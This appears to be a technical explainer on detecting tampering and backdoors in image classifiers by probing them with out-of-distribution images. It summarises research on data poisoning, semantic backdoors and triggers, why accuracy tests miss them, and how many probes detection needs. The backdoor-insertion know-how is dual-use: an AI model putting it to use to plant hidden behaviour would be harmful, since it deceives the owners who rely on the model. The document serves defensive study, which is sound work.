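# Detecting tampering in image classifiers with out-of-distribution probe inputs

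## What a probe test of a classifier tries to find out

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as the ten digits or the people enrolled in a door lock. Its output for a picture depends on its weights, the thousands or millions of numbers set by training. Anyone who can edit the weights can change the classifier's behaviour without changing anything a user normally sees. A probe test looks for such changes by sending the classifier chosen pictures, called probes (or markers or fingerprint samples in some papers), and examining its answers. One family of these tests uses pictures of things the classifier never learned to recognise.

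Suppose a company trains a face classifier and installs it on locks in its customers' buildings. A year later, the company suspects that somebody has altered the classifier's weights. It cannot read the memory where they are stored, but it can still send a lock a photograph and get back a name. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) starts from a real example of such an alteration. Other researchers had retrained VGG Face, a face recognition network, so that adding a pattern to a photograph made it return an identity of their choosing. On ordinary test photographs the altered network lost only 2.35% of accuracy on average, so its everyday behaviour would have given an owner little evidence of the change.

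### From a picture to a name

A classifier passes the pixel values of a picture through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The layer before the last produces the features, a list of numbers that condenses what the network has extracted from the picture. The last layer multiplies the features by one more matrix of weights and gets one score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For K classes with scores z_1 to z_K, the probability of class c is

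p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

If a face-recognition lock is built to recognize three people and scores a photograph 2 for Anna, 1 for Ben and 0 for Carla, softmax converts those scores to probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. People often read the largest probability as the classifier's confidence. Many devices return only the hard label, here "Anna".

Only the differences between scores matter in that formula. If 10 is subtracted from each, the photograph scores −8, −9 and −10, and the output is still 67%, 24% and 9%. A picture that fits nobody on the list can therefore produce the same fairly confident "Anna" as a picture of Anna. And since the probabilities must add up to one, some class has to have the highest. The classifier has no "none of the above" option, which *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) calls the closed-world assumption. A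 digit classifier that receives a letter will answer with a digit, as Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) note in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. A plain classifier has no way to reject such a picture, but designers can add one, for instance by rejecting any picture whose largest probability falls below a threshold, or by training an extra "garbage" class on miscellaneous images.

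An unseen class is a category that is absent from both the training data and the list of possible answers. Images of an unseen class are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, to varying degrees. For the lock, a stranger's face is near-OOD because it resembles the faces in the training set, while random noise is far-OOD. Neither has a right answer, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) says that with new classes, "the model has no hope of reaching a correct label".

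Every possible image can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with one label, and the decision boundary is where the predicted label changes. Altering the weights moves the boundary, but a tester who sees just the hard labels will notice only if the boundary has moved across one of the probes.

### What someone might have done to it

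From here on, tampering means any change to a model's weights that its owner did not authorise, harmful or not. Much of it is routine engineering. Fine-tuning continues training on a small batch of new data. Compression shrinks the model, for example by setting all weights below some threshold to zero. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32, so that the model fits a cheaper chip. Watermarking retrains the model to give particular answers to particular inputs, as proof of who made it. A maintenance contractor could do any of these with good intentions and still leave the owner running a model that nobody had checked.

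Le Merrer and Trédan applied all four modifications to small classifiers of handwritten digits. The accuracy of one classifier fell from 98.49% to 97.49% after compression, 97.54% after fine-tuning and 97.48% after watermarking. Quantization raised it to 98.51%, a net gain of two correct classifications on a test set of 10,000 digits.

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer on certain inputs and behave normally otherwise. Whatever activates it is called the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes several ways to insert a backdoor. An attacker can poison the training data by adding pictures that carry the trigger and the wrong label, so that the network learns the association along with its normal task. An attacker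 who gets hold of the finished model can retrain it or edit its weights directly, even without the original data. A rarer method hides the backdoor in the network's architecture, where a check of the weights alone would miss it.

Triggers vary. The TrojAI team often used a coloured polygon pasted onto a traffic sign, and made some work only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an attack on face recognition that used physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

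A natural kind of image activates a semantic backdoor, without any added pattern. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) build one by adding a set of unrelated pictures to the training data, all labelled as one known class. In one of their examples, a classifier of animals and vehicles learns to label fruit and vegetables "horse". They also train a face classifier with 100 identities on photographs of another person, labelled with the name of one of the 100. If that classifier controlled a door lock, the backdoor would let that other person in.

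How often this happens outside laboratories is unclear. NIST considers poisoning attacks hard to mount because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it lists involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, not image classifiers.

### Why the usual test misses a backdoor

People usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on labelled pictures that were not used in training. If none of those pictures contains the trigger, the backdoor does not affect the measured accuracy, however reliably it works.

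Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, showed that a tampered classifier can be about as accurate on clean images as an untampered one. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, they trained a classifier to mistake the first digit for the second whenever a single bright pixel appeared in the corner of the image. On clean images, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an untampered network, and for some pairs it was lower. On images with the bright pixel, the attack failed at most 0.09% of the time. In the paper's scenario, the customer accepts a model only if it reaches a target accuracy, so the attacker trains it to reach that target.

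Semantic backdoors are no easier to detect from a model's accuracy. In the face experiment by Berta and colleagues, average accuracy was 96%, and the poisoned models gave the attacker's chosen name to 96% of the photographs meant to trigger the backdoor. On their two main object-recognition tasks, the poisoned and clean models were equally accurate. By contrast, NIST points out that attacks meant to ruin a model's overall performance are usually visible in the standard metrics.

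A drop in accuracy can be evidence that a classifier has changed. If its owner recorded 98.49% and now measures 97.49% on the same 10,000 digits, the classifier is making 100 more mistakes, which would not happen by chance in an unchanged program. But this check requires a large labelled test set, and the drop doesn't indicate its cause. The single-pixel backdoors can change accuracy even less.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

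The company with the locks might want to know whether this is still the model it approved. It might also want to know whether the model was sound at the time of approval, which is a separate question.

Suppose a contractor quantizes the face classifier to save memory. The model is no longer the same, though nobody has done anything malicious. Now suppose instead that the company outsourced the training, and the supplier planted a backdoor before delivery. The company tests the model, finds it accurate, approves it and records its behaviour. If nobody changes the weights after that, every later comparison will match the record despite the backdoor, because the backdoor was already there when the record was made.

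The two questions also call for different evidence. To find out whether a model has changed, a tester can compare it with the model as it was when approved. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, one different answer is enough to show that it has changed. There is no such reference for judging whether a model is sound. Reese and colleagues found this a persistent difficulty, because when a network consistently misclassifies some category, it can be hard to tell whether it contains a trojan or is simply badly trained. False alarms were a major problem throughout their programme, and the evaluation team had to build test models that were as accurate as possible so that detectors would not just pick up ordinary mistakes.

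They also describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a network develops by itself when it learns a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trojan. So a test for soundness may flag a model that nobody has attacked, and whether that counts as an error depends on what the tester wanted to know.

### What the tester has to work with

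Which question a tester can ask depends on what there is to compare the suspect model with.

The lock company has the easiest task because it holds a trusted copy of its model, though that copy's recorded answers to a set of probes would also be enough. It sends the same probes to the lock and calculates the change rate, which is the share of labels that differ. If 7 of 100 probes get a different label, the change rate is 7%. This addresses only the first question, and the company learns nothing about soundness beyond what it already knew about the trusted copy. Probing also matters mainly under black-box access, where a tester can only send queries and read the answers. With white-box access, where the tester can inspect the weights, the company could compare the weights themselves or hashes of them.

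A second kind of tester knows what should have gone into the model but has no earlier version of it, so it cannot ask whether the model has changed. Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer and orders a model from a commercial training service. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe, so it can train its own models on the same data and test whether the supplier's model behaves like them.

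The test cannot require the supplier's model to match the authority's own models exactly, because parallel computation and numerical effects make even honest training runs produce different results. Berta and colleagues treat this variation as an opportunity for a dishonest supplier to hide a backdoor. The comparison therefore bears on soundness, but only in a restricted sense. If the training data were poisoned, the authority's models would inherit the backdoor too, and the supplier's model would look normal beside them.

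Someone who buys or downloads a finished model often has only the model. Reese and colleagues built their programme around this case because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or none of the training data. Without a record of the earlier model, such a tester cannot check whether it has changed, only whether it is sound. The evidence has to come from oddities in the model itself, such as assigning a suspicious share of unrelated pictures to one class. The tester may have white-box access, which helps.

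In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 60% of the defences examine or repair a trained model. They also found that researchers almost never test a defence against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the detection method and shapes the altered model to pass it. A good detection rate against attackers who don't know about the detector is therefore weaker evidence that it works than it looks.

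### Why use pictures of unfamiliar things

A probe test might run a face classifier on people who were not in its training data, or a digit classifier on letters. There are three reasons to try this, but all of them are guesses until someone measures the results.

Such images are easy to obtain. The lock company may not want to keep its customers' photographs for testing, and a buyer may never have had the training data, but either can collect pictures of strangers or teapots. A program can also generate unlimited random noise. But the availability of these images doesn't show which ones make useful probes, and pictures of strangers may work quite differently from pictures of teapots.

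Probe inputs don't need correct labels. A tester who compares a model's answers with recorded ones only checks whether they have changed, so if the model originally labelled a teapot "Anna", then "Anna" is the reference answer. But without correct labels, no single answer counts as a mistake on its own. The tester has to compare answers with a record, with other models' answers, or with the pattern expected from a sound classifier.

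The third reason concerns where the probe images lie relative to the training images. Training fits a network's decision boundaries to the training images. A careful attacker also tries to preserve accuracy on similar images, which keeps the nearby boundaries roughly in place. Nothing holds the boundaries in place far from these images. Le Merrer and Trédan reason that boundaries there have a large degree of freedom, so probes placed there should be sensitive to tampering. If they are right, a given change to the weights should flip more labels among unfamiliar images than among familiar ones.

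If training hardly constrains the answers to unfamiliar pictures, two models trained without tampering may also give different answers to them. An authority comparing a supplier's model with its own could then mistake an innocent difference for a backdoor. Even the lock company, if its probes go through the lock's camera and not straight into the classifier as files, needs the unaltered model to give a consistent answer when, say, the same stranger appears in slightly different light.

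## How classifiers respond to images of classes they never learned

When Le Merrer and Trédan moved from handwritten digits to faces, they had to rely on classifiers giving consistent answers to unfamiliar pictures. They sent five large classifiers 10,000 photographs from the test part of VGGFace2, a public collection. The 500 people in the test part are different from the 8,631 in the training part, so no classifier had the right name among its possible answers. Le Merrer and Trédan justify this by saying that a network that performs well "will output stable features for new images", and so will consistently predict the same class for each new input. They call this a classic procedure and do not test the claim on its own.

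The class scores depend only on the features, so stable features would give stable answers. "Stable" could mean that the features stay similar when the same image is submitted twice, across two images of the same unfamiliar object, or across two networks that received the same training.

### Three readings of "consistent"

On the weakest reading, the same weights give the same answer whenever they receive the same image. This is true, but it has nothing to do with good features. A classifier performs a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so even an untrained network with random weights would give one photograph the same wrong name every time. Le Merrer and Trédan use this determinism elsewhere in their paper, to argue that their test cannot raise a false alarm. (In practice, two chips may round numbers differently, which could flip a probe that lies almost exactly on a decision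 boundary.)

A stronger reading is that a network gives similar answers to different images of the same unseen class. If it labeled ten photographs of the same stranger "Anna", it would be responding to something the ten pictures share. The strongest reading is that independently trained networks also agree with each other, so a second network trained on the same data from different random starting weights would also label the stranger "Anna".

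The detection methods depend on different properties. Comparing a model's answers with recorded ones requires only determinism if the tester can send exactly the same files each time. If the probes go through the lock's camera, similar pictures must also get similar answers. Comparing a suspect model with freshly trained ones requires independently trained networks to agree, or at least to disagree by a predictable amount. Adversarial search from unfamiliar images requires a looser kind of agreement, because the tester must know how easily an untampered model can be pushed towards a class.

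When a classifier gives similar answers to images of the same unseen class, a tester who looks for bias towards one class can mistake this for tampering. For example, an untampered classifier that labels nearly every teapot "Anna" looks much like a classifier with a backdoor that teapots activate.

### Leaving out one class at a time

Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019), in *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, measured how similar a classifier's outputs are for different images of the same unseen class. They wanted to explain why small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a classifier, not to detect tampering, and they suspected that poor features were the cause. They reasoned that a network with rich features should represent an unknown thing as a mixture of known ones. In their hypothetical example, a network that has never seen a giant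 panda classifies it as 60% bear, because of its shape, and 39% zebra, because of its colouring. The network should then give roughly the same mixture for all pandas.

They call the test Raw Zero-Shot. "Zero-shot" learning means recognising classes that were absent from training, usually with the help of a written list of attributes, and here the network gets no such help. Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Kotyan and colleagues remove one class, say dogs, and train a network on the other nine. The result has nine possible answers, none of them "dog". They show it all 6,000 dog pictures and store the nine softmax probabilities for each. Then they calculate how far these lists of probabilities scatter around their average:

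spread = √( (1/n) · Σ_j |p_j − G|² )

Here p_j is the list of probabilities for picture j, G is the average of all the lists, and n is the number of pictures. Leaving out each of the ten classes in turn gives ten spreads, and the final score is their average.

A spread of 0 means that every dog got the same probabilities. With nine possible answers, the maximum is 0.94, which requires full confidence on every picture and labels divided evenly among the nine classes. ResNet, a widely used deep network, scored 0.64. LeNet, a much older and shallower one, scored 0.54, and CapsNet, which is built on different principles, scored 0.43. A fully confident classifier that labeled 75% of the dogs "cat" and split the rest evenly between "horse" and "deer" would get the same score as ResNet. So the answers are far from random, but a tester could not count on two dogs getting the same label.

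The older and simpler LeNet had a lower spread than any of the six deeper networks in the comparison, so these scores don't support the idea that better networks have more stable features. Kotyan and colleagues conclude that deeper networks give up some quality of representation in exchange for accuracy. That conclusion depends on the spread being a good measure of feature quality, which is doubtful.

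### Other ways to get a low spread

Suppose one classifier labels half of the dogs "cat" and half "horse", with full confidence each time. Its spread is 0.71. A second classifier gives every dog the same label as the first, but puts 60% on the chosen class and 40% on the other. Its spread is 0.14, so it looks five times as consistent even though its hard labels are identical. The spread depends on both how often the answers differ and how confident they are, so LeNet may score better than ResNet partly because its predictions are less confident.

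Label smoothing trains a network to give softer outputs, assigning the right class a probability of, say, 91% and each of the others 1%, instead of 100% and 0%. Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas (2022) report in *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences*, a revised version of the work, that label smoothing lowered ResNet's spread from 0.63 to 0.52. They interpret this as a tighter cluster, but softer outputs alone could produce a similar drop, and the score doesn't show which explanation is right.

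A collapse onto one class also lowers the spread. A broken classifier that labeled every image "cat" would have a spread of 0, as would one that gave all nine classes 11% for every image. A semantic backdoor that labels all fruit "horse" would bring the spread for fruit close to 0. A very low spread could therefore be a warning sign of a backdoor.

CapsNet's first place deserves little weight because the 2022 article reports two different spreads for the undefended network, 0.43 in one table and 0.10 in another. For the other seven networks, the same two tables differ by at most 0.03. CapsNet also computes its outputs as vector lengths rather than with an ordinary softmax, so its score may not be on the same scale as the others.

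### The second score and its normalisation

Kotyan and colleagues also wanted to check whether a network mixes the known classes in the right proportions. Since nobody knows how much of a dog is "really" cat, they used a second network as the reference. This standard classifier learned all ten classes, dogs included. They show it the same 6,000 dogs, ignore the probability it gives to "dog", and look at what it gives to the other nine classes. The score compares the totals:

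second score = ( Σ_c |H′_c − H_c| ) / (N − 1)

H_c is the total probability that the network trained without dogs gives to class c over all 6,000 pictures, H′_c is the corresponding total from the standard classifier, and N is 10. A low score is supposed to mean that the two networks respond to the same resemblances.

In the 2019 version, most of the deep networks scored close to 660. These scores mostly measured how confidently the standard classifier recognised dogs, although they look like a large disagreement between the networks. The network without dogs must distribute all its probability over nine classes, so its totals add up to 6,000. The standard classifier can assign most of its probability to dogs. If its totals for the other nine classes add up to almost nothing, the score will be close to 6,000/9, or 667, whichever of those classes each network associates with dogs. ResNet's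 655 is what one would expect if the standard classifier left about 2% of its probability for the other nine classes.

The 2022 article rescales the standard classifier's leftover probabilities before comparing them, and the CIFAR-10 scores fall sharply.

| Network | Spread | Second score, 2019 | Second score, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 0.43 | 386 | 97 |
| LeNet | 0.54 | 474 | 116 |
| WideResNet | 0.58 | 660 | 417 |
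| DenseNet | 0.61 | 658 | 315 |
| VGG | 0.61 | 646 | 271 |
| NIN | 0.63 | 646 | 186 |
| AllConv | 0.64 | 634 | 150 |
| ResNet | 0.64 | 655 | 234 |

The new scores are easier to interpret because both sets of totals add up to 6,000. ResNet's score of 234 means that about 18% of the probability would have to move from some classes to others for the two networks' totals to match. For WideResNet, the figure is about 31%. The scores for the other two datasets in the study, Fashion-MNIST and a subset of ImageNet, are the same in both versions to the second decimal place, so they were apparently not corrected.

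Even the corrected score is weak evidence that two networks agree. It compares totals, so if one network labels the first dog a cat and the second a horse, and the other network does the reverse, the differences cancel. It also magnifies the probabilities that a classifier gives to wrong classes, which may be tiny when it is nearly certain of the right one. Oddly, label smoothing lowers ResNet's spread but raises its second score from 234 to 593. Kotyan and colleagues take this to mean that smoothing favours features special to one class. A likelier cause, at least in part, is that smoothing trains the standard classifier to divide its remaining probability equally among the wrong classes, which won't match a network that classifies dogs as cats.

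### Whether separately trained networks agree

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two networks with about the same accuracy can still differ on unfamiliar pictures. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data, without favouring any one of them. They trained a ResNet-50 network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the normal test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

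They then used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. On average, any two of the networks gave different labels to 51% of these pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. A second group of 30 larger networks, all fine-tuned from one network pretrained on 300 million images, differed on 25% of the ObjectNet pictures and 9% of the ordinary ones.

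The ResNet-50s labelled only 26% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly, but a pair of them gave the same label to 49%. Both can be right on at most 26% of the pictures, so they made the same mistake on at least 23%. With 1,000 possible labels, that much agreement would almost never happen by chance. Networks with the same training therefore behave alike on many unusual pictures, but they differ far too often for a tester to treat one different label as a sign of tampering.

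ObjectNet images, however, have correct labels, because their objects belong to classes the classifiers learned. This is also true of the images in another of D'Amour and colleagues' tests, which is relevant to probing through a camera. They fine-tuned ten eye-disease classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Performance differed more from one classifier to another on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

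Another way to compare networks is to map their decision boundaries. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, picked three CIFAR-10 training images at random. The three images define a plane through the space of all possible images, and points on that plane are blends of the three. The researchers recorded the labels that two networks gave to 2,500 points on the plane, repeated this for 500 planes, and calculated the share of points on which the labels matched.

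Two ResNet-18 networks with different random starts matched on 80% to 87% of the points, depending on the training algorithm. Pairs of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, matched on 70% to 75%. Wider networks generally matched better. Networks of different designs matched less well, except that the convolutional ones, such as ResNet and VGG, all had similar boundaries. An authority that trains its own models for comparison should therefore copy the supplier's design as well as the data.

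The good match had one exception. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18s of increasing width on data with 20% wrong labels. In networks just wide enough to memorise the training set, the regions broke up into small fragments that differed in every run. This did not happen in much narrower or much wider networks.

These maps cover blends of training images, so they show roughly how a classifier responds between familiar pictures. We can learn little from them about its response to strangers or teapots, because images of an unseen class may lie elsewhere.

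### Agreement on classes that no network has learned

There is less direct evidence on unseen classes. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) tested networks trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes with pictures from the thousands of other classes in the full collection. In one striking but hand-picked example of agreement, 105 different models classified a photograph of a viceroy butterfly as a "fox squirrel".

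The same work graded the unseen classes for each model by how hard they were to recognise as unfamiliar. Classes that were hard for one model were often easy for another, and the most difficult grade was the only one in which all the models had any classes in common. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) also warns against choosing test images with one network in mind. ImageNet-O, an earlier test set of unseen classes, was designed to fool ResNet-50, so it misjudges how other models cope with unfamiliar images. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that even models trained independently with the same method differ greatly in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs.

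Disagreement among several networks can indicate that a picture belongs to a new class, if the networks give the same label to familiar pictures but different labels to new kinds. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, explain that this method fails when the networks agree too much on the new classes. An ordinary group of networks trained on five CIFAR-10 classes separated them from the other five with an AUROC of 0.80. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen new picture gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

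Forcing classifiers to disagree about new pictures worked better. The method starts with a trained classifier and a batch of unlabelled pictures, some from familiar classes and some from new ones. It gives the whole batch one arbitrary label, such as "cat", and trains the classifier a little longer on the batch and the original data, stopping before it gets worse at the familiar classes. Repeating this with other labels produces more copies of the classifier. The copies still mostly agreed about familiar pictures but gave the new ones different labels, and the AUROC rose to 0.89.

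This is close to how one would plant a semantic backdoor, and it shows that the original training does little to determine a network's predictions for classes it never learned. A few extra rounds of training can change those predictions for a whole unseen class while accuracy on familiar classes stays high. Ordinary training doesn't require independent networks to make the same predictions for that class. If they do, it is because the same data and design tend to produce similar behavior.

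Accuracy can't help predict how often models agree on images of an unseen class, because every model's accuracy on that class is zero. The two are related on unusual data whose classes the models had learned. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for estimating a model's accuracy without labels, found that agreement between models ranks them well by their accuracy on such data. The rank correlation was 0.93 on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of familiar objects, and 0.98 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images.

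### Very unfamiliar images

There is a different reason to expect consistent answers for images far from the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as images become less familiar, a network's output often drifts towards one constant list of probabilities. That list is close to the share of each class in the training data, which is the best guess one could make without looking at the image. For a network trained on equal numbers of images from ten classes, it is about 10% for each class.

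Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, with five training runs each. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a small separate model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily this model could do so, the closer the main network's outputs tended to be to the constant. The trend held for several network designs and training objectives. It failed for some inputs, including adversarial ones, which are altered to mislead the network, and the researchers say they can't yet predict exactly when it will occur.

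Their explanation is that the signal from an unfamiliar image weakens as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds a fixed set of numbers, the biases. Training images produce signals that line up with the few directions the weights pass on strongly. An unfamiliar image's signal lies partly outside those directions, so it loses strength at each layer. By the end, the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every image. When Kang and colleagues computed the output from the biases alone, it came very close to the class shares in the training data. They also proved a version of the effect for simplified networks, in which training leaves each layer with close to a single direction that can carry a strong signal.

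So the answers become consistent because the features fade, which is almost the opposite of what Le Merrer and Trédan had in mind. This consistency is also of little help to a tester who sees only hard labels. If ten classes all have about 10%, the top class may lead by a fraction of a percentage point, so two independently trained networks could give nearly identical probabilities and still name different classes. A tester who sees the full softmax output can compare them much better.

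In some networks, the scores instead keep growing linearly as the input moves away from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts both patterns as real and attributes the difference to the architecture and the number of input dimensions. It considers the drift to a constant more dangerous in one respect, because a moderate, plausible answer arouses less suspicion than an obviously extreme one. Kang and colleagues' experiments also mostly changed the style or quality of pictures whose classes were known, so it is uncertain how far the drift applies to a clear photograph of an unknown object.

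For pure random noise, Somepalli and colleagues have a mathematical argument. Take one output of the network, such as the probability of "cat", for images with n pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L times the typical (root-mean-square) change in the pixels. Then for an image of uniformly random pixels, the output lies within t of its median value with a probability of at least

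1 − L · exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, so a smooth network gives almost the same output for nearly all random images. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. If L is 10, at least 92% of random images get a probability within 0.1 of the median.

Real networks may be less smooth than that. If an attacker can move an output from nearly 0 to nearly 1 by changing each pixel by 3% of its range, L must be at least about 33. The guarantee is then useless for CIFAR-10 images, though it still works for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, where n is about 150,000. The argument also applies to only one network at a time. It gives no reason to expect that two networks will have the same constant, or that the top class will stay the same when the leading probabilities are close.

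### How much depends on the class left out

Many of these experiments treat one class, or a few, as unknown. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that choice can matter. The paper studies anomaly detection rather than supervised classifiers. In anomaly detection, a program is trained only on normal data, without class labels, and then scores how unusual each new image is. A common way to test such programs is to treat nine classes of a dataset as normal and the tenth as the anomaly.

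Ascárate and colleagues held out each class in turn and tried three standard scoring methods, giving 30 combinations per dataset. When they compared CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel, the held-out class scored as more normal than the normal data in 43% of the combinations. The figure was 50% when they first compressed the images with a neural network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothes, the pixel-by-pixel figure was only 3%.

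The cause seems to be overlap between classes. In CIFAR-10, 76% of a picture's nearest neighbours belong to other classes, compared with 24% in Fashion-MNIST. A held-out class may therefore lie among the known ones, closer to the bulk of the normal pictures than many normal pictures are. Reversing the score doesn't help, because only some held-out classes would need it, and in real use nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will appear.

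A supervised classifier uses labels to separate the known classes, so these percentages don't carry over to it. Its response also depends on the class, however. In the work by Kotyan and colleagues, ResNet's average spread of 0.64 has a standard deviation of 0.13 across the ten held-out classes, and WideResNet's corrected second score of 417 has a standard deviation of 181. All ten classes came from the same dataset as the familiar ones, and Kotyan and colleagues left classes from other datasets to future work. If the lock company measured how its classifier responds to pictures of teapots, it would still have to measure the response to bicycles separately.

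## Comparing a deployed model's answers with recorded ones

The company with the locks can check whether its face classifier has changed without deciding which labels are correct. Before installation, it runs a set of probes through the trusted copy and records the label of each. A year later, it sends the same files to a lock and compares the two lists. This is the test in *TamperNN*, where Le Merrer and Trédan report tampering as soon as one label differs, since an unchanged classifier always gives the same answer to the same file. The company only has to keep the probes and one label for each, and the lock only has to return a name.

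*PromptLA* (2024), a paper on checking image generators, describes the same rule as standard practice for classifiers. It also explains that a tester with white-box access would instead compare hashes (short digital summaries) of the weights after removing the network's structural symmetries. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes a hash of the raw weights but not what the network computes. Recorded answers can therefore reveal tampering only if it changes the classifier's answer to at least one probe.

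### Four ways to choose the probes

Le Merrer and Trédan compare four kinds of probe. Ordinary test images are the baseline. Another kind is an image with every pixel set to black or white at random. The standard format for handwritten digits is 28 by 28 pixels, which allows 2^784 different images of this kind, almost none of which look like a digit. These random images are far-OOD, and the tester needs no knowledge of the model to make them.

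A tester who can read the trusted copy's weights can look for more sensitive probes. One method makes small random changes to the weights and keeps images whose labels change, in the hope that these images will also be sensitive to deliberate changes. Another uses the model's gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the scores, to place images close to a decision boundary, so that a slight shift of the boundary should change their labels. Later methods such as *SDBF* develop this idea further.

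### How many probes the test needs

Let p be the change rate for one kind of probe. A single probe picked at random misses the change with probability 1 − p. If the probes are independent, all s of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^s, so the chance of detection is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)^s.

To reach a chosen chance of detection d, the tester needs

s ≥ ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p)

probes. For small p and a target of 99%, this is roughly 4.6/p, so a change that affects half as many images takes about twice as many probes to find.

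Le Merrer and Trédan planted a backdoor in a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The backdoor changed the network's answers for about 5.2% of ordinary test images and 45.6% of random-pixel images. At the unrounded rates, a tester has about a 42% chance of detecting the backdoor with ten test images and a 99.8% chance with ten random-pixel images. A 99% chance requires 86 test images or 8 random-pixel images.

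None of these probes has to contain the trigger, because the retraining that planted the backdoor also moved the decision boundaries elsewhere, and the probes detect that side effect. The random images changed label almost nine times as often as the digits, which supports Le Merrer and Trédan's idea that boundaries far from the training data move more easily. However, the result comes from one kind of backdoor in a small network, and random noise is unfamiliar in a very different way from a photograph of a stranger.

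### When the probes change together

Le Merrer and Trédan assume that the probes are independent. For any one altered model, this holds if the tester draws each probe separately and at random, but not if the probes resemble one another, as ten frames from one video of a stranger would.

In the worst case, ten such frames always change label together, so sending all ten is no better than sending one. With a change rate of 0.052, the chance of detection would then be 5.2% instead of 42%. In the best case, no two probes would ever change together, and ten of them would detect the change 52% of the time. Similar probes can therefore lower the chance of detection much more than unusually well-spread ones can raise it.

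Random-pixel images might have this problem even though a program generates each one separately. Somepalli and colleagues showed that a sufficiently smooth network gives almost the same output for nearly all random images, so an alteration could change the labels of the whole batch or of none. In the backdoored digit network, the labels of slightly under half the images changed, so they did not all change together, but they might in another network.

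Even with well-chosen probes, the tester usually doesn't know what kind of alteration to expect. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for ordinary images. They altered each of nine classifiers (three network designs, each trained on three datasets) in six ways, with five variants of each type of alteration. They compared the labels each classifier gave to 500 ordinary images before and after each alteration.

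The change rates in the table below come from the cited work, and the other columns follow from the formula. "Targeted change" means retraining the model to misclassify one particular image, and "bit flips" means reversing at most five of the bits that store the weights.

| Alteration | Change rate, ordinary images | Detected with 10 probes | Detected with 100 probes | Probes needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
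| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.24% | 2% | 21% | 1,917 |
| Targeted change | 0.86% | 8% | 58% | 534 |
| Bit flips | 2.33% | 21% | 91% | 196 |
| Backdoor with a checkerboard trigger | 6.44% | 49% | 99.9% | 70 |
| Setting small weights to zero | 11.61% | 71% | over 99.9% | 38 |
| Quantization to 4–8 bits | 21.09% | 91% | over 99.9% | 20 |

If all six alterations are equally likely, 100 probes detect tampering 78% of the time on average. Putting the average change rate, 7.1%, into the formula gives 99.9% instead. That figure is too high because extra probes add almost nothing once detection is nearly certain, so the easily detected alterations can't make up for the hard ones. Even 78% is too optimistic, because each rate in the table is itself an average over different classifiers and variants, some of them harder to detect than others.

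The 6.44% for the backdoor is close to the 5.2% that Le Merrer and Trédan measured on digits, although the networks and images are quite different. Hoque and colleagues allowed the backdoor to lower accuracy on normal images by up to three percentage points. The single-pixel backdoors of Gu and colleagues raised the error rate by at most 0.17 points, so a more careful attacker may leave fewer changed labels.

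### Results on handwritten digits

Le Merrer and Trédan's accuracy figures for compression, fine-tuning, watermarking and quantization put a lower limit on the change rate of their digit classifiers. A prediction that goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, has changed label, so if accuracy moves by one percentage point, at least 1% of the labels have changed.

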